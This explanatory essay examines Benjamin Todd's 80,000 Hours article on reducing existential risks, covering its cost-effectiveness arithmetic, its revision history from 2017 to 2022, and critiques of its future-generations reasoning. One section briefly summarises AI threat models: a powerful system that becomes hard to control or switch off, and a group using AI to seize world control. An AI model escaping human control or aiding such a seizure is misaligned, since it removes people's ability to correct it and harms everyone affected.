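# Benjamin Todd's "The case for reducing existential risks" (80,000 Hours, 2017 to 2022)

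## What did the article argue?

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on choosing one. The charity is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose the donations and jobs that benefit others the most. Pierson and Gibert date the movement's name to 2011 in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. The movement was at first best known for backing global health charities, such as those that prevent malaria, and later gave a growing share of its attention to threats to humanity's long-term future.

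80,000 Hours first published Benjamin Todd's *The case for reducing existential risks* in October 2017. The article's central claim is that humanity's first priority should be to survive, because a civilisation that lasts can solve its other problems later.

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied it in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* to any risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A conventional world war, however horrible, doesn't meet this definition because humanity could eventually recover. Todd follows later usage and calls such a disaster a global catastrophic risk. Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk because it covers only outcomes that no humans survive. Todd cites Bostrom's definition but uses extinction risk in most of the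 article's calculations.

### From asteroids to AI

The article starts with natural extinction risks. An asteroid a kilometre wide might destroy civilisation, and astronomers put the chance of one hitting Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century. For all natural extinction risks together, 80,000 Hours uses an upper limit of about 1 in 300 per century from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a trustee of the charity. That is small, but much higher than many people guess. In surveys by the researcher Spencer Greenberg, over 30% of respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million.

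Nuclear weapons gave a handful of decision-makers the power to wreck the whole world. Todd retells the near misses of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In one, a Soviet submarine captain who was out of radio contact mistook dummy depth charges for real ones and ordered a nuclear strike on the American fleet, but a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent. 80,000 Hours concedes, based on modern climate models, that a nuclear winter severe enough to kill everyone is very unlikely. It still doubts that the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next century is below 0.3%, roughly the upper limit for all natural risks.

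The comparison is loose because the natural figure covers extinctions, while the nuclear figure covers wars that permanently end civilisation, which some people might survive. In a January 2022 comment on the forum version, *The case for reducing existential risk* (2017), Todd said he wanted to give asteroids and nuclear war less emphasis because both risks are small, and to avoid the surveys because their results vary so much.

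Todd ranks climate change below nuclear war. He expects 2 to 4 degrees of warming and cites estimates of a 10% chance of more than 6 degrees. He thinks it unlikely that even 13 degrees would kill everyone directly, though the upheaval could make other disasters more likely.

The greater worry is technology that nobody has built yet. The influenza of 1918 killed over 3% of the world's population, and genetic engineers may soon be able to make a virus that is just as contagious, deadlier, and able to spread undetected for years. Nuclear bombs are fairly easy to control because they need huge factories and rare materials, but a couple of people with biology doctorates might be able to make a virus in a laboratory. In 2006 *The Guardian* bought segments of the smallpox genome by mail order.

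On AI, Todd begins with chimpanzees. They are much stronger than humans, yet humans are in charge, and Todd puts this down purely to intelligence. Building something far more intelligent than people would therefore put the human position in doubt. 80,000 Hours sets aside the idea of computers "turning evil" and gives other reasons for fear:

- One group could use a powerful system to gain control of the world. Todd's parallel is the Soviet Union, which might have become the dominant power had it built nuclear weapons ten years before the United States.
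- A system could have consequences that nobody intended, since people would struggle to predict what something smarter than themselves would do.
- A sufficiently powerful system might be difficult to control, and its deployment therefore hard to reverse.

Losing control of an AI system would turn an accident into an existential risk, because people can repair an unintended outcome as long as they can still switch the system off. The article doesn't explain step by step how control would fail, and Todd instead refers readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Todd uses a 2017 survey of AI researchers to estimate about a 4% chance of a major AI disaster in the next century.

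Todd also allows for dangers that nobody has thought of. People in 1900 would probably not have named nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or AI among the greatest risks to civilisation. Todd writes that each new technology is a little like a bet against a single number on a roulette wheel, in that humanity nearly always wins but could occasionally lose everything. Based on all these risks, 80,000 Hours uses a working estimate of over 3% for the chance of extinction in the next century. It acknowledges that experts' estimates are probably biased upward, since people who study extinction tend to already think it important.

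### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours compares world problems by their scale (how many they affect), neglectedness (how few people work on them) and solvability (how easily more work brings progress).

Todd multiplies the 3% by a mid-century population of 10 billion and gets 300 million expected deaths. That is probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause over the century. A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people without causing extinction would add another 100 million expected deaths.

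The argument so far leaves out everyone not yet born. To include them, Todd quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan on nuclear war. Sagan assumed a static population, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a future of 10 million years, roughly how long a successful species lasts, which gives about 500 trillion future people. By this count, extinction is a million times worse than a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. Todd adds that the argument doesn't depend only on the number of lives, because the future could contain far more of whatever a reader values.

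For neglectedness, 80,000 Hours offers these very rough figures:

| Cause | Spending per year |
|---|---|
| Research on AI safety | $10 million |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | $1 billion |
| Nuclear security | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Money reaching the global poor | over $250 billion |
| Climate change | over $300 billion |
| Social welfare in the US | $900 billion |
| Luxury goods | $1.3 trillion |
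| Research and development worldwide | $1.5 trillion |

The rows of the table do not all measure the same thing. According to the article's notes, the $250 billion for the global poor is an estimate of poor people's income, at about a dollar a day each, rather than of spending to help them. The pandemic row uses a narrow definition, and a broad one would give $10 billion or more. Neither problem affects the AI row, which uses an estimate of $9 million for 2017. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, AI safety would still receive less money than anything else in the table.

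Todd uses economics to explain why existential risks are neglected. If the United States pays to prevent climate change, the whole world benefits, but Americans receive only about 5% of the benefit because they are about 5% of the world's population. Every country therefore has a reason to underspend and hope that others will pay. Future generations would gain the most, but they can't vote or pay for the work today. Reducing existential risk is thus a public good shared across countries and generations, and Todd expects such goods to be among the most underfunded.

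Todd concedes that existential risk is weakest on solvability, because it lacks the decades of evidence on what works that global health has. Todd argues that scale and neglectedness more than make up for this, and that there is plenty to try. Some of the work targets a single risk, such as better disease surveillance, smaller nuclear stockpiles, or computer science research on keeping powerful AI systems under control. Only about 20 people then worked full-time on that AI research. Broader work would help against many risks at once, including unforeseen ones. Examples include better decision-making in government, foods that can grow without sunlight, and shelters, which would help against pandemics and nuclear winter but not against AI. The article also recommends building capacity for later, through research into global priorities and a larger community of people who care about the problem.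 As a danger comes closer, Todd would move resources from broad work to targeted work.

80,000 Hours also states what might change its mind: a hundredfold increase in the resources going into these risks.

### Todd's answers to objections

Todd agrees that reducing existential risks would be much less valuable if civilisation will not last long anyway, but he thinks the chance of a very long future is large enough to justify trying to protect it. The article doesn't estimate that chance, although the value of the work depends on it.

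Todd responds to the worry that the future may hold more bad than good by arguing that people want it to be good and are increasingly able to make it so. Factory farming is the obvious counterexample, with perhaps 30 billion animals a year in terrible conditions by 80,000 Hours' estimate. 80,000 Hours accepts that welfare has not clearly risen if these animals are included, but expects wealth and meat substitutes to shrink the problem. Its fallback argument is that survival keeps options open, because later generations can study whether civilisation should grow or shrink, a choice that extinction would remove. It concedes in a note that this argument works only if moral inquiry is possible and people will act on what they learn.

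Others agree that the long-term future matters but propose different ways to help it. One is to stop the world from getting locked into something terrible, such as a totalitarian state made permanent by surveillance, or a future with suffering on an astronomical scale. Todd grants that such work could be even more important, but he finds most of the proposals less developed and sees them mainly as a stronger reason to manage the arrival of AI well. Another proposal is to speed up progress, which Todd rejects. He argues that a researcher who discovers a vaccine probably just makes it available sooner, since somebody would have found it eventually, and that the world already spends over a trillion dollars a year on new technology, some of which creates the risks.

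### How much do future generations add?

The philosopher David Thorstad later made the sharpest criticism of the step from present deaths to future generations. One of his targets was a 2013 paper by Bostrom that Todd drew on heavily for the three tests, so the criticism bears directly on Todd. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a century each. Cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives.

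Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the multiplication but objects to the use of the word "risk", because Bostrom's figure is a cumulative risk over ten million centuries. If every century carries a risk r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. For the chance of surviving all ten million to reach even one in a hundred million, r has to fall to one or two in a million. Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. A seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, and nobody alive can do much about most of those centuries.

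Thorstad's other complaint concerns background risk: people saved from a pandemic may die out from something else soon afterwards. A second paper, *High risk, low reward*, gives the simplest version, which assumes that every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With Todd's 3% risk, that is about 32 centuries, compared with the 100,000 assumed in Sagan's calculation. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so eliminating it gains only one century's worth of value, and cutting it from 3% to 2% gains a third of a century. With 10 billion people living a hundred years each, that is about 3.3 billion lives, or about 33 times the 100 million expected deaths the same cut would prevent among people alive now. On these assumptions, counting future generations still strengthens Todd's case, but not by the "millions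 of times" that the article claims.

How much this weakens the case depends on r, the background risk per century. Thorstad reworked a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme, counting only the reduction in risk during this century. Under the estimate's most favourable model, the programme originally cost $5 or less per year of life saved. With Thorstad's change, the cost is $250 to $1,000 if background risk is 20%, and $13 to $50 if it is 1%. The best global health charities cost roughly $100, so biosecurity is more cost-effective only at the lower risk. Under the estimate's other two models, it costs $1,800 or more and is less cost-effective at both levels of risk.

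The argument can avoid this objection if risk is high now but will soon drop very low and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose a 20% risk per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. In *High risk, low reward*, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Todd seems to hold a view like this, since he writes of navigating humanity through its most dangerous period. But the roulette comparison suggests the opposite, because every new technology is another spin and nothing makes the later spins safer. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for the hypothesis too weak, but he doesn't answer one of them, which is that advanced AI might end the danger by giving a single authority the power to manage every other risk.

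The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) relies on that possibility in a reply to Thorstad, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger argues that if humanity has a 10% chance of being able to reach near-zero risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills it first, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 100, which hardly matters beside estimates as high as 10^52 future people. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, similarly thought it overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad answers, in the interview with Pierson and Gibert, that defenders can give up several zeros to any one objection but may run out if they concede to all of them together. The blogger's reply preserves Todd's conclusion but makes it depend on a premise the article never argued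 for, that lasting safety is within reach.

Todd credits extinction prevention with all the descendants it makes possible, but credits malaria nets with none. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2023) trace this kind of asymmetry to an assumption that population always recovers from any disaster short of extinction, so saving lives today has no lasting effect on population size. Population does recover if natural resources limit it, as Malthus thought, because survivors have more to live on and raise more children. But recovery doesn't follow if social norms set family size, or in the standard economic model of fertility, where scarce labour raises wages and parents therefore give up more income when they spend time on children.

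If a war destroyed half the world's people and half its capital, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages would stay the same, and in the economic model parents would have no reason to change how many children they have, so the population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been. The war would eliminate half of all present and future lives, and extinction would eliminate all of them, so in proportion to the number of people killed, the war's long-run damage would be as bad as extinction's. By the same reasoning, saving a life and providing that person's share of the world's capital would add future lives. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and the capital costs another $40,000. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that $100 spent on both adds about 1,000 times as many future lives as a well-known estimate gives for $100 spent on biosecurity.

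They caution against taking that number literally. It depends on one model of fertility holding indefinitely, regardless of cloning or mind-uploading, and they accept that Todd's kind of argument looks stronger if resource limits bind again in the far future. Their comparison between disasters also assumes that governments already spread money across risks so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good for people now alive. Todd's claim about neglect contradicts this assumption. If Todd is right, preventing extinction may still be the better use of money, but the reason would be that so few people fund it, not simply that so many people are yet to be born.

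## How did the article and its risk estimates change between 2017 and 2022?

80,000 Hours revised the article for more than four years but often added new figures without removing the old ones. The last version therefore contains two conflicting sets of risk estimates, one mostly from 2017 and the other from 2020.

### Dating the revisions

The article has no changelog and explains only one change to its figures, a tenfold increase in a cost estimate. The rest of its history has to come from the dates in its notes, 80,000 Hours' listings, and readers who quoted it.

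The article has had at least three titles. The earliest, "Why despite global progress, humanity is probably facing its most dangerous time ever", appears in the links for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*. It then became "The case for reducing extinction risk", and finally "The case for reducing existential risks".

Three other sources preserve parts of the earlier text. Giving Compass, a website for donors, published excerpts. TORCH, an Oxford humanities centre, wrote *The Noise That Keeps Me Awake* for visitors to a science festival. The page recommends the article and repeats some of its numbers. It is undated but mentions the growth of Extinction Rebellion, a movement that began in 2018. Michael Aird (2020) included two of the article's figures in a database of existential risk estimates.

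| Date | Change or state of the article | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2017 | 80,000 Hours publishes the article | 80,000 Hours' listing of the audio version |
| 30 October 2017 or later | At least two notes change | Retrieval dates in the notes |
| August 2018 or later | A cost estimate by Greg Lewis goes in | Retrieval date in a note |
| About 2019 | The text apparently gives a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 | TORCH |
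| By 20 May 2020 | The text gives a total risk of at least 3%; the web address says "extinction risk" | Aird |
| August 2021 or later | The warming forecast cites the UN climate panel's sixth assessment | Publication date of that assessment |
| 8 June 2022 | Last listed update | 80,000 Hours' listing of the audio version |
| November 2022 or later | The text mentions a podcast episode with Bear Braumoeller, who studies war | Release date of that episode |

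The last row means that small edits continued after the "last" update.

Todd's forum version is dated 1 October 2017, almost four weeks before publication. Its current text must be later than that, because one of its notes cites a page retrieved on 17 October. The post also links to the newer "existential risks" address, while Aird was still linking to the older one in 2020. Somebody probably posted or rewrote it later and gave it an earlier date.

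The most important addition is a table of risks from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020. The table probably first appeared in the June 2022 update, because Todd wrote on the forum in January 2022 that he would like to bring the article into line with the book and that this hadn't happened yet.

### Where the 2017 figures came from

The estimate of about 4% for AI combines two answers from a single survey. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 350 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). The median answers were a 50% chance within 45 years and a 75% chance by the end of the century. The researchers also divided their probabilities among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, and the median for the worst,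 "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%. 80,000 Hours multiplied 0.75 by 0.05 to get 0.0375, or about 4%.

This is a rough way to estimate extinction risk. The worst category includes outcomes that some people survive. It also has no deadline, so it might include damage done after 2100 by a machine built in 2090. The answers about timing depended heavily on wording, as the article says in a note. When asked directly for the date at which the probability would reach 50%, researchers put it about 40 years away, but they put it 90 years away when the survey asked about particular occupations first. When the survey instead asked for the probability at 40 years, the median was only 30%.

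Timing hardly affects the result, though. The 45-year median pointed to 2062, which looks far too late in 2026, but even if such machines were certain to arrive this century, the result would only rise from 3.75% to 5%. It depends much more on the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which was a guess. 80,000 Hours suspects that this guess was too low because AI researchers make their living from the technology. Aird notes other weaknesses, including that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't, and that the conferences represented machine learning better than AI as a whole.

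The nuclear figure has even less support. Todd gives no calculation for the 0.3%, which seems to come from the comparison with natural risks that follows it. 80,000 Hours had already published a higher estimate in a 2016 profile of nuclear security by Peter McIntyre. Aird reads the profile as implying a 2% to 20% chance of a significant nuclear war that would reduce humanity's future potential by 30%, which gives an expected loss of 0.6% to 6%.

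The total of "over 3%" is strange because it is lower than the 4% given for AI alone. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since 4% is over 3% and some AI disasters would leave survivors. But the last version says "We've argued" for this total, and the text contains no earlier argument for it. Aird's entry shows that the article already gave the figure by May 2020, so the argument was probably in a passage that 80,000 Hours later cut.

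### The missing survey

A second leftover suggests that passage also described a survey of disaster risks. 80,000 Hours cites "the survey we covered earlier" for the 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, but no survey earlier in the text gives such a figure. Grace and colleagues asked about the effects of AI, and the article's other surveys asked the public about extinction.

The reference does fit an older survey. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the guesses of people at a conference on such risks in Oxford that July. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100, with separate answers for a million deaths, a billion deaths, and extinction. These are some of the medians:

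| Cause | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Weapons using molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All causes | not asked | 19% |

TORCH gives the same 19% and credits it to 80,000 Hours, as though the charity had calculated it. It also combines the figure with Todd's estimate of what 10,000 more people working on these risks could achieve, saying they could cut the chance of extinction "from 19% to 18%". The festival organisers may have found the number elsewhere, but their use of it and the orphaned reference are together strong evidence that the early article included the 2008 survey.

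80,000 Hours had good reason to drop it. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves told readers to take the results with "a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some participants may have left a blank to mean zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to think such catastrophes probable. The participants rated nanotechnology weapons as dangerous as AI, whereas Todd's article describes atomic manufacturing as much less imminent. But 80,000 Hours kept the survey's billion-death figure, which Todd uses to add 100 million expected deaths to the toll from extinction. Readers now can't identify the survey behind that figure.

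### Ord's estimates beside the old ones

The last version says that many experts put the chance of extinction in the next century between 1% and 20%. For the low end, it cites an estimate of around 1% from the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and for the high end, Ord's 1 in 6. The range may be older than Ord's book, since the 19% estimate from 2008 would fit the top of the range just as well.

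Ord's table gives a separate estimate for each threat over the next hundred years. Most of them differ from the figures that were already in the article:

| Risk over the next century | Elsewhere in the article | Ord's table |
|---|---|---|
| AI | about 4% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | no figure | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | over 0.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | less than nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
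| All natural risks | at most 1 in 300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | over 3% | 1 in 6 |

The article points out that Ord's figures cover existential risk, not only extinction. This broader definition may partly explain why his estimates for AI and total risk are higher, but it can't explain why his estimates for nuclear war and natural risks are lower, because it should raise those too.

The new figures better support Todd's claim that nuclear war is a bigger threat than nature, since they put the risk from nuclear war ten times higher. They don't support his claim that nuclear war is also a bigger threat than climate change, because Ord gives both the same odds.

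The later sections don't use the new estimates. Todd's 300 million expected deaths still come from the 3% total. MacAskill's figure of 1% would give 100 million, and Ord's would give as many as 1.7 billion if every existential catastrophe killed everyone. At 1%, Todd's comparison could easily show the diseases of poverty killing more people than existential risks, since Todd says in a note only that those diseases are unlikely to kill more than 300 million.

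The article also says the experts' figures are "about one million times higher than what people normally think". This compares Ord's 1 in 6 with the lowest result from Spencer Greenberg's surveys of the public, a median of 1 in 10 million over 50 years. Greenberg repeated the survey three times and got higher medians, one of them 1 in 100. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024) makes the claim look worse, because it found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, about a third of Ord's figure and five times MacAskill's. By then, 80,000 Hours had noticed that it was underestimating public concern, and had discussed a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023).

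In the version that Giving Compass excerpted, Todd called 2 to 4 degrees of global warming "bad, but survivable", and warned that the extreme cases would make large parts of the Earth "functionally uninhabitable" and force at least a massive reorganisation of society. The last version drops that warning and changes "survivable" to "survivable for our species". It keeps the 10% chance of more than 6 degrees, but attributes it only to "some estimates". The revision is clearer about extinction but fits the new title less well, because a reader concerned with existential risk would also want to know how likely extreme warming is to cause a permanent collapse.

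Other details in the 2022 text are out of date. It still describes North Korea's nuclear programme as being on everyone's mind "today", and still calls Ord's research on natural risks an "upcoming paper", though its source is a lecture from 2015.

Todd knew that the article was out of date. In the January 2022 comment, he defended its approach of showing that extinction risks are neglected and too large to ignore, whether or not a reader accepts longtermism. But he considered the data and arguments in *The Precipice* more thorough and current, and normally referred people to the book or to a podcast with Ord instead. The June update added Ord's estimates, but Todd's argument still used the old ones.

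### Can anyone estimate these risks?

A more basic objection is that none of the numbers deserves much confidence. Aird couldn't tell whether Todd's 0.3% for nuclear war measured extinction or a permanent collapse. MacAskill's 1% is similarly unclear, because the article calls it a risk of extinction and Aird lists it as existential risk. Specialists still use the terms loosely. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, defines existential risk to include permanent collapse, but says it may use the term interchangeably with extinction risk.

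Aird also warns that the estimates in the database are not independent, since many of the people who made them had talked to one another or seen one another's figures. Agreement among the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially since they could all share the upward bias that 80,000 Hours concedes.

Simon Beard, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, catalogued such estimates with colleagues in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and came to think that it is sometimes best not to put numbers on these risks. Beard's reasons, given in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a 2018 forum discussion, were that nobody has a good model of how humans would die out and that commentators tend to pick one number from a researcher's wide range and ignore the rest.

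People also repeat risk estimates without their context. Beard's example is the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. Stern needed an ethically acceptable reason to value future welfare slightly less than present welfare, and he chose the possibility that there would be no future. People now quote the figure as a forecast of almost 10% per century. Similarly, the festival page presented the conference participants' 19% as 80,000 Hours' own calculation.

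Beard's other complaint applies to any table that lists threats separately, as Ord's does. Beard doubts that a pandemic would kill everyone, but worries that one could cause a nuclear-armed state to collapse and lose control of its weapons. Analysts could count the resulting war twice, under both pandemics and nuclear weapons, or miss it altogether if those assessing each threat leave it to the others.

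Careful people disagree widely about the risk from AI. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, estimated the risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor's figure for engineered pandemics was 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's, although it covers only extinction. According to Aird, Fodor considered just one route to an AI catastrophe, leaving out misuse and competition between powerful systems, and said nobody should take the estimates very seriously. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed some of Fodor's inputs and offered much higher numbers. Elsewhere Shah had put the risk from AI systems working against humans at about 5%, close to the result of Todd's calculation, and Aird thinks Shah later raised this to about 9%.

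Gregory Lewis, whose cost estimate appears in Todd's article, argued in the 2018 discussion that the size of the total risk may not matter much. He said that for someone who counts future generations, the case for reducing existential risk looks similar whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, and that the main disputes are about ethics and whether the work succeeds. Another participant replied that the difference matters a great deal to people with other values, because if the risk is high, the work would also be a very effective way to save people already alive. Todd can't rely on Lewis's argument, because he claims that the work is plausibly the top priority even if only the present generation counts.

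### How the figures have aged

The forecasts in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), posted eleven days after the June 2022 update, support Todd on AI more than on anything else. They gave a 1.56% chance that AI would cause extinction or near-extinction by 2100, at least five times the chance of near-extinction from all other causes combined. They put the risk from engineered pathogens at 0.07%, nearly 50 times lower than Ord's estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics. The total risk in these forecasts is below Todd's 3%, and almost all of it comes from AI.

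The article's estimates of neglect have become outdated faster than its estimates of risk. Its figures of $10 million a year for AI safety research and 20 people working on it full-time date from around 2017. The field has since grown to roughly a thousand people or more, at least a fiftyfold increase. The hundredfold increase that might change 80,000 Hours' mind is further off than this growth suggests, because it refers to resources for all existential risks together, and pandemics and nuclear security already received billions. If spending on AI safety had grown only fiftyfold, it would be about $500 million a year, still less than any other cause in Todd's table received in 2017.

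## Does the case hold if only people alive today count?

80,000 Hours claims that reducing existential risks is "plausibly the top priority" even for someone who ignores every benefit to future generations. This is a demanding claim because the work would have to beat the best charities at helping people alive today. It could fall short of that and still be well worth doing, and governments could still be spending far too little on it. For the comparison, Todd picks the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets and which the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends as an exceptionally cheap way to save lives.

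If spending $100 billion lowers the chance of extinction over the next century by one percentage point, it saves an expected 100 million lives out of 10 billion, at $1,000 each. The Against Malaria Foundation needed about $7,500 to save a life in 2017. At that rate, lowering the risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than malaria nets as long as it cost less than $750 billion.

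Todd calls the $100 billion figure plausible but gives no evidence for it, and an earlier version of the article used $10 billion.

### The tenfold revision

In June 2018 the article put the price of a percentage point at $10 billion, or $100 a life. By September 2020 it gave the higher figures, but the page still listed October 2017 as its last update and didn't mention the change. RandomEA, an Effective Altruism Forum user, noticed this by comparing the live page with an archived copy. On 17 September 2020 RandomEA raised it in a comment on an unrelated post, Koehler's *80,000 Hours user survey closes this Sunday* (2020), and asked the charity to note and explain changes of this size.

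Six days later, the user HowieL replied for 80,000 Hours that the charity hadn't changed its mind. The paragraph was meant only to show how existential risk work could compete with top charities at saving the lives of people alive today, and the author had decided that figures "more conservative than 80k's actual rough guess" would make the point better. The charity changed the date only for major updates. The last version of the article has a footnote, of the kind RandomEA had suggested, that quotes the old text and gives much the same explanation.

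The $1,000 figure is therefore an illustration, deliberately more cautious than the charity's own guess. At that figure, existential risk work looks 7.5 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, down from 75 times at $100 a life.

RandomEA then pointed out that the malaria figure was also out of date. GiveWell estimated the cost per life at $3,280 in its final version for 2017, $4,104 in 2018, $2,331 in 2019 and $4,450 in September 2020. The lead shrinks to about 4.5 times with the 2020 figure and just over 2 times with the 2019 figure. The last version of the article still uses $7,500.

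RandomEA thought that adjusting for uncertainty could eliminate the rest of the lead. If a guess is two or four times as favorable as a carefully researched estimate, there is a good chance that it is ahead only because it is too optimistic. 80,000 Hours concedes that the comparison is unfair in this way and that something other than malaria nets, such as policy advocacy, might help the present generation more.

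### The careers figure

80,000 Hours makes a similar claim about careers, which is more relevant to its readers than how to spend $100 billion. It says that if 10,000 talented young people worked on these risks, they could achieve "something like a 1% reduction", and each would save 1,000 lives in expectation.

The arithmetic is wrong on either reading of "1%". A fall of one percentage point saves 100 million lives, or 10,000 for each person. A relative fall of 1% lowers a 3% risk to 2.97%, which saves 3 million lives, or 300 each. A relative fall would give the answer of 1,000 if the total risk were 10%, but Todd's calculations use 3%.

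Todd compares this with donating $1 million of one's salary to the Against Malaria Foundation over a lifetime, which would save about 130 lives. All the figures for direct work are higher than that. But at GiveWell's 2019 estimate, the same donation would save about 430 lives, so the donor would do more good than someone who saves 300.

### Gregory Lewis's model

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, worked out the cost more carefully. The model has four steps:

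1. The world has 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total.
2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, so it is 1 in 10,000 each year.
3. Spending $1 billion a year cuts the risk by a relative 1%. One year's billion therefore lowers that year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%.
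4. With ranges of uncertainty around these inputs, the billion saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation. The cost per year of life is between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

80,000 Hours converts the mean of $9,200 per year of life to about $300,000 per life. That probably overstates the cost, because $1 billion divided by 330,000 years of life is about $3,000 a year, or $100,000 a life. The mean seems to be an average across simulated cases, and cases where the money achieves almost nothing raise it. Someone who wants to save as many expected lives as possible should use the lower figure, which is still far above the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

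Lewis concluded that, for someone who cares only about people alive today, reducing existential risk is "a good buy" compared with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare, but unlikely to be the best buy. Todd, who had already linked to Lewis's model in the article, replied on 20 April 2018 that the risk is above 1% and that "we can reduce it much more cheaply than your guess". The last version of the article adds that the next $1 billion might save lives for under $100 each if it went to the most neglected problems, such as AI safety and biosecurity.

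The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. At $100 a life, $1 billion saves 10 million people, which requires the risk to fall by 0.1 percentage points. In Lewis's estimate, $1 billion lowers it by 0.0001 points. Todd's higher estimate of the risk, 3% instead of 1%, accounts for only a factor of three. Todd must also assume that the money removes about 3% of the risk where Lewis assumes 1%, which accounts for another factor of three.

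The remaining factor of 100 comes from how long the benefit lasts. Lewis assumes that spending a billion protects the world for only one year. A commenter calculated that if it instead cut the whole century's risk by 1%, Lewis's other inputs would give a cost of about 40 per year of life, and Lewis agreed that this would be 100 times better. In dollars, that is about $1,300 per life, less than the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, even with Lewis's low estimate of the risk.

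The right assumption depends on the work. Disease surveillance protects people only while it is funded, whereas a reliable method of controlling advanced AI might need to be invented only once. Another commenter on Lewis's post assumed that there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of safety research would remove 1% of this risk. That gives $125 per life saved, though the commenter admitted they were probably less optimistic than this.

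The weak point in all these models is the estimate of how much risk the money removes. A third commenter had helped build a similar model at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would cut the risk by one percentage point, a figure the commenter said was "just pulled from the air". *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (AI Impacts, 2016) put the annual cost of cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01% at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. The top of that range is more than 3,000 times the bottom. Lewis's figures imply a cost of about $100 billion for a cut of that size, which is well inside the range. Todd's figure of $100 a life implies about $100 million, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate.

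Todd's figure of under $100 per life saved also applies only to the next $1 billion. If AI safety funding has grown fiftyfold since 2017, to about $500 million a year, the field now spends $1 billion every two years. Later money probably achieves less, since Todd's own average over $100 billion is $1,000 per life.

### Who counts as alive today?

Todd's calculation uses a figure of "about 10 billion people alive today". That is the article's forecast for the middle of the century, and it includes many people who haven't been born. When Lewis wrote, 7.6 billion people were alive.

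Many of those people will also die of something else before any disaster happens. On Lewis's figures they have 32.5 years left on average, so if extinction is equally likely in every year of the century, only about a third of them would still be alive when it happened. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then saves about 25 million people alive today instead of 100 million. Todd's $1,000 per life saved becomes about $4,000, close to GiveWell's 2020 figure for malaria nets. The people saved would also be older than the young children whom nets mostly save, so each would gain fewer years.

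This correction matters less if the danger comes soon. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the years of American life saved would go to people alive in 2025. Lewis thought the risk was probably lower now and higher later, which would make the correction larger, but since 2018 people have come to expect advanced AI much sooner.

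Counting disasters that kill only some people would strengthen Todd's case, because work against extinction also prevents these disasters and they are much more likely than extinction. A commenter on Lewis's post guessed that including them might raise the value of the work tenfold.

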